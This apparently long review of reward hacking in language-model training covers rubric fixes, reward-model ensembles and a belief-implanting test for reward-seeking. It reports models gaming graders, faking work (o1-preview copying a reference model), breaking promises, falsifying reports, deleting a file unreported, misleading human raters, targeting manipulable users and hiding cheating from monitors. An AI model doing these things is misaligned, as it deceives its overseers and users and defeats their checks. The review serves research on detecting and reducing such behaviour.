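The simplest repair is to add a criterion for each trick that developers notice. He et al. added two to every rubric. One required the response to be free of odd artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other required its last sentence to be complete. They report that this solved the problem and that the false claims and overlong answers returned without it. But they give only examples and do not report how often the behaviour occurred.

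They also trained the judge on experts' marks, which raised its F1 score from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as that of o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. They found this judge harder to fool, again based on examples. The judge still gives many wrong marks, which a policy could exploit.

Almost a year later, *OPD Before RL* (2026) still reports high marks for responses that claim to be correct. The researchers searched for such claims by keyword and had another model regrade the responses. That model was told to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as satisfied. Quoting evidence should make it harder to credit something that isn't there, but it can't reveal a requirement missing from the rubric. The keyword search can also miss claims worded differently.

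A rubric also cannot rank responses that all earn full marks. By step 600 of one run, all eight responses earned full rubric credit on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, only other terms in the reward, such as length penalties, could determine which response training favoured.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random part of it at each training step. They score all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A fixed template that satisfies the "well organised" criterion then earns credit for it only on the steps that include it.

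The method makes narrow advantages noisier without reducing them on average relative to broad ones. Let $\delta_k$ be how far a response's mark on criterion $k$ is above the average for its group, and let $f$ be the fraction of criteria dropped. Before scaling, the response's lead over the group has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

if each criterion is dropped independently. Take $f=0.5$ and a response that leads by 4 points. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, its average after dropout is 2 and its standard deviation is also 2. If four criteria contribute one point each, the average is still 2 but the standard deviation is only 1. The broader advantage gives training a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition for why the method might work, and have not shown that it causes the gains.

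They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge. The tests were a difficult part of HealthBench and ResearchQA, a set of research questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold scores out of 100 were:

| | Peak score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, no dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
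| Science, no dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about 50% dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across three model sizes, the late scores improved by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria generally worked best. In medicine, dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping none. Each condition was run only once, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

Even with dropout, the gold score fell after its peak. In science, it fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5 would have been better than continuing to train with dropout, but finding that peak requires a gold judge or another reliable signal. Dropout mainly limits how far the gold score falls when training goes on too long.

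Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together, which removes both 50% of the time. This raised the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

No form of dropout can penalise a flaw that the full rubric ignores. Dropout also doesn't correct the judge's errors on the criteria that remain. In science, marks that GPT-4o-mini gave but the gold judge rejected made up 37.3% of all marks without dropout, and still made up 29.5% when training dropped about half the criteria.

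### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for omissions in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. One model writes a response that earns full marks but contains a serious defect. For a question about the capital of France, the response might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If a separate model confirms the defect, another revises the rubric. The revision takes effect only if the bad response now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

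On pairs of responses where the better one was known, RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better response higher in 77.09% of cases, averaged over nine test sets with ties counted as half. The best competing method reached 73.97%, and rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt reached 70.11%. RubricArmor's accuracy fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response. The average number of criteria barely changed, so the improvement came from better criteria, not longer lists.

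The gains carried over to training. The researchers generated rubrics for 2,000 user requests and trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other rubric generators. It raised the smallest model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the strongest competitor. RubricArmor also led in every comparison that controlled for length or style, which suggests that its gains didn't come from longer or more heavily formatted answers.

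This is only indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces gaming. The experiments compared the final models but didn't track whether the training judge's score diverged from an independent score. The rubric also stays fixed once training begins, so a policy can still find defects that the attacking model missed. If the model that confirms defects can't recognise a particular error, the revised rubric will probably miss it too. Even a complete rubric depends on the judge that applies it, and that judge can still give partial credit and match loosely.

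## Do models learn to please the judge instead of doing the task?

A policy that is rewarded for work it hasn't done may not have learned anything about its judge. Pang and colleagues' translation model, for example, filled its output with ellipses simply because training had made a rewarded pattern common. A score can also rise because the text has become more convincing to the judge, or because the model infers what the judge will reward and produces it. The three explanations need different kinds of evidence.

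A habit is tied to the situations in which it earned reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how its work is scored. If the behaviour is a habit, it should continue where it no longer earns reward and hardly change when the model learns that graders now want something else.

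If the judge accepts a larger share of the model's wrong answers after training than before, the model's text has become more convincing. Researchers need to know the right answers to measure this, because approval also rises when answers improve. As with other specification gaming, this can happen without the model reasoning about the judge.

A model reasons about reward when it represents what its grader rewards and acts on that. A remark in its written reasoning, such as that the grader checks only the format, is weak evidence of this, because the remark may not have caused the action and a model can act on a belief without writing it down. A better test is to change what the model believes about the grader, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

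*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an online post from 2025, argues that models had gone from gaming rewards by accident to doing it intentionally. In one of its examples, researchers asked o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, to make a training script run faster without changing what it did. After several failures, the model wrote a script that copied the finished reference model and added random noise to look like training, which is hard to explain as a habit. The post also notes that most public examples came from programming.

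### Wrong answers that convince people

The main early evidence on convincing text comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used human judges. The researchers applied ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. In the other, it wrote programs for coding exercises. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers.

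Training made the outputs more convincing but no more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. If half of a model's answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong answers raises overall approval by 12 points, even if no more answers are correct. The trained model defended wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few tests people ran.

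Wen and colleagues then repeated the training with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or for a program that passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, people found the explanations unconvincing and often answered "unsure". The researchers conclude that the imperfect reward had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. The comparison doesn't fully isolate that effect, because the perfect reward didn't depend on the explanations. It therefore removed any incentive to explain a correct answer well, along with the incentive to mislead people.

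The time limit probably matters too, since someone with an hour and the full passage would catch more invented evidence than someone with five minutes. But people who compare answers for a living also work quickly, so the experiment may be close to how developers collect preferences.

Later work found similar behaviour with other judges. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else. By 2026, judge models had largely replaced people in such experiments. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a weak judge, described earlier, stronger models rejected a growing share of the new credits the judge gave. Much of this evidence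 concerns prose, so convincing text is the best supported of the three explanations outside programming, and all of the evidence can be explained without assuming that the model reasons about its judge.

### What reward-seeking is and how to measure it

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, introduces a measurement for the third explanation. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model internally represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scorer in a test, or a monitor after release. The definition covers models that treat approval as an end in itself and models that seek it to protect some other goal.

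A reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts, which presented a false claim as fact. In one copy's documents, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is

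$$\text{gap} = p_{\text{for}} - p_{\text{against}}$$

where $p_{\text{for}}$ is how often the model uses list comprehensions when the grader wants them and the other party does not, and $p_{\text{against}}$ is how often it uses them when the two parties have the opposite preferences. A positive gap means that the model tends to side with the grader.

Changing only the model's belief about the grader would not have been enough, because a model that learns that graders like comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them to help the user. The researchers saw this in early experiments. They chose documents over a line in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a line or recognise it as a test.

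To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because its training had not worked well.

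The method also picked out two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Because the invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, the larger gaps suggest that the training taught them something broader than those tricks, at least in programming.

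### How reward-seeking changed during training

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The researchers tested three choices of coding style across 14 kinds of programming task. The gap in favour of the grader grew from the early version to the late one, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two of those other parties. If the model had only become better at absorbing documents, the gap should have grown in those comparisons too.

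The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on programming tasks combined with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why, though later versions may have recalled the documents less often in some settings.

Because coding style is harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the test using honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could not finish the job without it. One set of documents said that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this.

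| Version of o3 | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate before it had seen any documents. Documents saying that graders reward finishing the task changed this little. Documents saying that graders reward honesty made the model keep its promise almost every time, even though those documents also said that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same contrast between the early and late versions.

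That is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader can control this model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that they control most of it, because the researchers had to implant them first. The increase over training comes from a single run of one model family, on mostly short programming tasks. Since the method took a lot of adjustment to work, a small gap in another model could mean either that it does little reward-seeking or that the documents failed to implant the beliefs.

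Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, and suggest that a chat model might be most sensitive to reward in conversation. In one hand-picked example that comes close to this, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. A late version of o3 reasoned about the grader and answered 4. A policy trained to write summaries would show the equivalent behavior if its summaries changed after it learned that graders reward, for example, confident wording over accurate wording. The same method could test for this directly.

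Reading a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for measuring its behavior. In tests for reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%. Anthropic also examined Claude Opus 4.8's internals during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. Such awareness is not in itself reward-seeking, since a model can be aware of what a grader prefers without acting on it.

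### Eight opportunities to cheat

The o3 versions were unfinished, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested finished models in May 2026. They used eight tasks, five of which involve no programming, and in each one a model can score well by doing something unintended.

| Task | What counts as gaming | Programming? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link to a rating form more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones | No |
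| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one about a different tool | No |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota | No |
| Multiple choice (two tasks) | Choosing a wrong or harmful answer described as high-scoring | No |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer where the task description is missing | Yes |
| Coding problems (two tasks) | Passing all the tests, including one whose expected output is wrong | Yes |

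Every leading model in the study gamed most of the tasks at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least. These were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The figures for customer service and email are slightly inflated because the researchers take the difference between two rates and count negative differences as zero. Random variation would therefore give a model that treats both cases alike an average score above zero.

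In all four pairs of open models compared before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, gaming increased, by between 32% and 170%. It rose by an average of 301% on the programming tasks and 43% on the others. Much of this training uses mathematics and code, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to prose. A 43% rise is still substantial, but it covers sales records and multiple-choice answers as well as conversation, and none of the eight tasks involves writing an essay or a long explanation.

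If gaming came mainly from deliberate reasoning, models should game more when they reason more. The researchers found a weak effect in this direction: all six models they compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one task where more effort reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all. Some of their gaming therefore looks more like habit than deliberate reasoning, and reasoning may sometimes give a model the chance to reconsider.

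Instructions only partly reduced gaming. In the programming tasks, which had no honest way to get full marks, the researchers told the models that they could skip a task or give up. This cut gaming on data entry to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. It worked less well on the coding problems. Across the three tasks, it made no difference or slightly increased gaming for models from companies other than OpenAI and xAI.

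Forbidding the specific trick reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. In the sales task, the rate fell almost to zero. The researchers acknowledge that some of that gaming may have come from uncertainty about what the task allowed. Gaming again fell less on the coding problems, as one would expect of a habit that training had rewarded many times. Developers can forbid only the tricks someone has already thought of, so such instructions would probably achieve less in ordinary use.

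### Does gaming spread?

A model that learns to cheat on tests might also become less trustworthy in general. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat, through invented documents or its prompt, and then trained it in some of the programming environments Anthropic uses for its own models.

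MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model that learned to cheat. As soon as it cheated in more than 2% of episodes, its scores began to worsen on six tests of other misconduct, including sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims. The scores did not worsen in a comparison run that penalised cheating in the same environments, and the documents alone did not worsen them either. Learning to cheat is therefore the likely cause, although the researchers also found that changing the training prompt can weaken the link.

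Training models on cheating that causes minor harm can also make them cheat when the harm would be serious. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models on examples of low-harm cheating, and their rate of successful cheating on high-harm tasks rose from 28% to 78%. When models were trained only on tasks without oversight, the rate of cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were invented and had a similar structure, so the models didn't have to generalise very far. Cheating doesn't always spread to new tasks. In EleutherAI's experiments, described earlier, Qwen 3 models often failed to carry a trick from one programming problem to another.

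Cheating can also spread between agents without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. According to a summary in Newsroom America, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. The behaviour carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

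Vaid also found that rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. An agent calculating what would earn reward should have taken the rejection as a warning, so this looks more like imitation. The main result is about coding agents, and the experiments changed what the agents saw without changing their parameters. The nearest equivalent for prose would be a group of writing agents that read one another's accepted drafts. Imitation could plausibly spread a padded or falsely confident style among them too, but the coding result doesn't show how quickly.

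### Lower rates in the newest models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five of the leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. A commenter on the 2025 post about deliberate hacking had predicted that models would probably admit to it if pressed.

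Figures published in December look much better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks. The table also includes results for two Anthropic models from 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*, and for an earlier Google model from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

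| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Low rates are clearly achievable, but a new model won't necessarily have one, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen came out in the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra.

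The averages can also hide large differences between scenarios. An average of 4.1% over 25 scenarios could mean a small amount of cheating in all of them, or cheating every time in one and almost never in the rest. In the second case, the average would greatly understate the risk for a user who needs that one task. Even a rate of 0.8% would mean about eight cases daily for a company whose agents complete a thousand similar tasks a day.

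Differences between the tasks probably account for some of the contrast with July. Gray Swan tests models on ordinary work, while capability evaluations push them towards the limit of what they can do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck. A model could therefore cheat rarely on Gray Swan's tasks and often on harder ones.

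Less visible gaming doesn't necessarily mean less gaming, because some cases may be missed. Missed cases are a serious problem in long, open-ended work. HackBench, a Meta benchmark described in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), tests whether models can find the cheating steps in 169 records of automated research. Each record contains 264 commands on average, typically only one of which is cheating. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.88 out of 100, and most of the others scored below 53. Missed cases are less of a concern for Gray Swan's results, because its researchers wrote the scenarios and know what cheating would look like in each.

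A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Højmark and colleagues show one case where GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents models from memorising them but not from noticing that a situation looks staged. Training can also hide gaming. The 2025 post describes an OpenAI experiment that penalised a model whenever a monitor found cheating in its written reasoning. The model stopped mentioning its cheating but cheated only slightly less.

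The simplest explanation of the December figures is still that some developers have greatly reduced this kind of cheating, since a deleted file or an altered test counts as cheating whatever the model writes in its reasoning. But we can't tell from the figures why a model behaved well, because a model that follows its user's wishes and one that expects graders to punish cheating would both score close to zero. Højmark and colleagues' method could distinguish them by checking whether the good behaviour continues when the model's beliefs about what graders reward are changed.

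A low rate of cheating by agents is only indirect evidence about how models behave when they write prose. An agent's actions leave a record that someone can check, but a reader who doesn't know the answer can't tell a persuasive wrong explanation from a good one. Gray Swan has a separate test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate on it was 17.0%.

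## What errors does an ensemble of reward models remove?

A reward ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the scores, usually by averaging them. If one model overrates a confident wrong answer, another may give it a low score. Models trained for the same task should agree about familiar text, which the human judgements cover, but may disagree about unfamiliar text, where they must extrapolate. Disagreement can therefore reveal that at least one score is wrong.

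An ensemble could average the scores of five classifiers for the customer-support replies described earlier. If one classifier gives the false "problem solved" reply 0.95 and the other four give it 0.30, the average is 0.43. This is below the 0.60 that ordinary replies earn, so training makes the false reply rarer. But if three of the five give it 0.95, the average is 0.69, and the false reply still becomes more common.

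Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with similar accuracy can disagree about which output is best. They trained 25 models to score summaries of Reddit posts, using the same preference data and changing only the random seeds. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 40% of the time.

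### Ways to make the members differ

An ensemble takes the least compute to build when its members differ only in their fine-tuning seed. They all start from one pretrained model, so the developer repeats only the fine-tuning, but then has to keep several models in memory and run each of them on every response.

Sharing parts of the network reduces the computing resources an ensemble needs. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) gives one 1.3-billion-parameter model three output layers and uses the lowest of their three scores. The resulting policy earned about as much gold reward as one trained with three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies parts of one network into eight "experts", trains them together, and averages their parameters into a single ordinary model. In tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the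 better versions of this method generally earned more gold reward than ensembles of four separately trained models. The gold reward still declined after its peak, so some gaming remained.

Varying the pretraining seed is much more expensive because every member needs its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models at each of three sizes. No run covered the whole text collection, so each model was also trained on a different sample of it. Few developers could afford to pretrain several models at the size of current large ones, but developers can instead start from open models that different companies have already pretrained.

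Reward models built on different model families can favour different answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. An ensemble built entirely on Gemma would probably share the preference for "Love", while the members of a mixed ensemble would at least disagree.

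Members can also learn from different preference data, but this requires either more human judgements or a smaller share of the existing ones for each member. Using different data also may not remove what the members inherit from a common base model. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on two separate datasets, the difference between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma was surprisingly durable.

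Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so two ensemble members can rank the responses identically while their scores differ by ten points. This offset does no harm when scores are averaged, because it is the same for every response and disappears when training subtracts the group mean. But it can distort a median or a minimum, since the member with the lowest offset could set the minimum every time. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during reward-model training that keeps each pair's scores centred near zero.

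### What averaging leaves behind

Let each of $k$ members have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The variance of the average error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

The second term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the first stays the same:

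| Correlation between errors | Variance left with 5 members | Variance left with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 68% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.6, five members leave 68% of the variance, and adding more can't bring it below 60%. The typical size of an error is the square root of the variance, so it falls by only 18% with five members. Three members leave 73% of the variance, so the fourth and fifth add little. Ahmed and colleagues stopped at three because Coste and colleagues had found no gain from more.

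The formula describes only how errors vary around their average. If every member overrates bulleted lists by half a point, an ensemble of any size will too.

Disagreement between members can't reveal such a fault either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u_i$ of its own. If these parts are independent, then

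$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{k},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{k-1}{k}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

where disagreement means the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The shared error appears only in the first expression. With five members and $\sigma^2=1$, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the variance of the ensemble's error from 0.68 to 0.92 but lowers the expected disagreement from 0.32 to 0.08. The ensemble looks more certain as it becomes less reliable.

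A more sophisticated statistic wouldn't help either. Suppose the lists in any set of scored responses are all half a point worse than they seemed, and every member's error on lists is half a point larger. The scores would be exactly the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

### Different pretraining and shared faults

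Coste and colleagues had already found that ensembles reduce overoptimisation when a gold model supplies the preference labels. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles trained on human judgements and were less optimistic. Their tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversations, and summarising news faithfully. They compared single reward models with five-member ensembles whose members differed in either fine-tuning seed or pretraining seed. A larger reward model, trained on the same data, supplied the gold reward.

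They first used the ensembles to pick the best of many responses. These are the shares of prompts on which the chosen response scored higher than one from the original policy, with the largest reward models and averaged scores:

| Reward used for choosing | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
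| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

On the Reddit summaries, using different pretraining seeds cut the share of prompts without a win from 14.7% to 10.0%, partly because models with the same pretraining score each other's choices too highly. When a single 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above the average summary. Models with the same pretraining scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it only 1.68 points above.

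Reinforcement learning moved the policy further and exposed larger differences. The following gold rewards are for helpful replies with the smallest reward models, which had 220 million parameters:

| Reward used in training | KL penalty 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, averaged | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds, averaged | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

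With a single reward model, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.05 lowered quality. With an ensemble of models from different pretraining seeds, quality improved at that step and declined only when the penalty was weakened again. The ensemble delayed the decline under stronger optimisation but did not prevent it.

Different pretraining did not always give ensembles a clear advantage. For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same, 2.37 and 2.36, compared with 1.73 for a single model. The gold model may also have scored outputs too highly, since it was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, detected more gaming.

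The outputs had faults that every reward model in the ensemble rewarded. About half of the replies in the helpfulness task became lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data. The Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the posts. The news summaries, trained for faithfulness, became shorter and left out numbers. Ensembles helped little with the news summaries, probably because every classifier gave high scores to summaries that included less.

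The training data did not favour lists, so the reward models in the ensemble probably all came to prefer them by extrapolating in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move a policy into that region.

### What more members can achieve

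Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave these results a theoretical basis in December 2026. They treat each member as an independent draw from all the reward models a training recipe could produce, and call the average of those models $\bar r$. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy optimised for it approaches that of a policy optimised for $\bar r$. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of members, so halving it takes about four times as many.

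If the recipe's errors cancel on average, $\bar r$ is the true reward, and the policy approaches the best one possible under the KL penalty. If the recipe tends to produce reward models that overrate lists, the policy approaches the best one for a reward that overrates lists. Adding members then makes the result more predictable but doesn't correct the error. When only the fine-tuning seed varies, all members share the same pretrained model, so adding members doesn't remove that model's biases.

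The theorem gives a rate but no useful number for an ensemble of five, because the constant in front of $1/\sqrt{k}$ can be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest absolute reward. For $M=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that constant is almost 5 billion.

The exponential weights described earlier show how much an ensemble could help. At β = 0.1, a response that a reward model overrates by one point gets about 22,000 times the weight it should. If half of that error is specific to that model and a large ensemble averages it away, the factor falls to 148, which is still large enough to make a rare bad response common.

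Afrin and Shihab study a more limited kind of optimisation, in which the ensemble picks the best of $n$ responses. Let $v$ be the variance of the ensemble's average error. If the errors are normally distributed, then apart from any offset common to all responses to the prompt,

$$\text{expected overstatement of the chosen response}\;\le\;\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

The expected loss in quality, compared with the best response available, is at most twice this. Since $v$ multiplies $\log n$, an ensemble that leaves 68% of the variance has the same bound with 1,000 responses as a single model has with $1{,}000^{0.68}$, or about 110. With a correlation of 0.6 between members, even an unlimited number of them would only reduce that figure to about 63. By this measure, an ensemble makes errors harder to find, but searching through more responses can still find them.

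The bound also covers other distributions if large errors are rare enough. The false support reply violates this condition because it appears once in 1,000 replies and its error is about 32 standard deviations from the mean. Using the variance in the formula would limit the expected overstatement for the best of 1,000 replies to 0.11, but selection with a single classifier would choose a false reply 63% of the time, for an expected overstatement of 0.60. Afrin and Shihab acknowledge that covariance alone doesn't guarantee the condition, and that their results don't cover policy training in which the errors change with the policy.

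They also tested five judges on school mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem from a very small language model. Picking the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. The ensemble did slightly better than its average member and overstated quality much less. None of the other ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

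In a separate audit, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.56 between their errors. The true correlation may be lower, because the audit measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge's score appears as an error shared by all four.

### Are judges from different companies independent enough?

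Combining reward models built on different companies' language models removes some biases specific to one model family. *RewardBench 2* compared reward models on responses from eight language models and found one such bias. The reward models ranked text from their own base model, or a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. Mixing companies helps less with mistakes that models from every company make, and those are common.

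Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged how one sentence relates to another, and an answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones, and by the same formula, any number of equally correlated judges would provide no more than about 2.6 independent ones would.

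On a second task, choosing the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, while its best single member was right 95.5%. On the sentence task, Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, which raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On the sentence task, pairs from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, and pairs from different companies had a correlation of 0.39. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

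Ambiguity in the questions can't be the main explanation, because even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Some of these "errors" may still be defensible answers to ambiguous questions.

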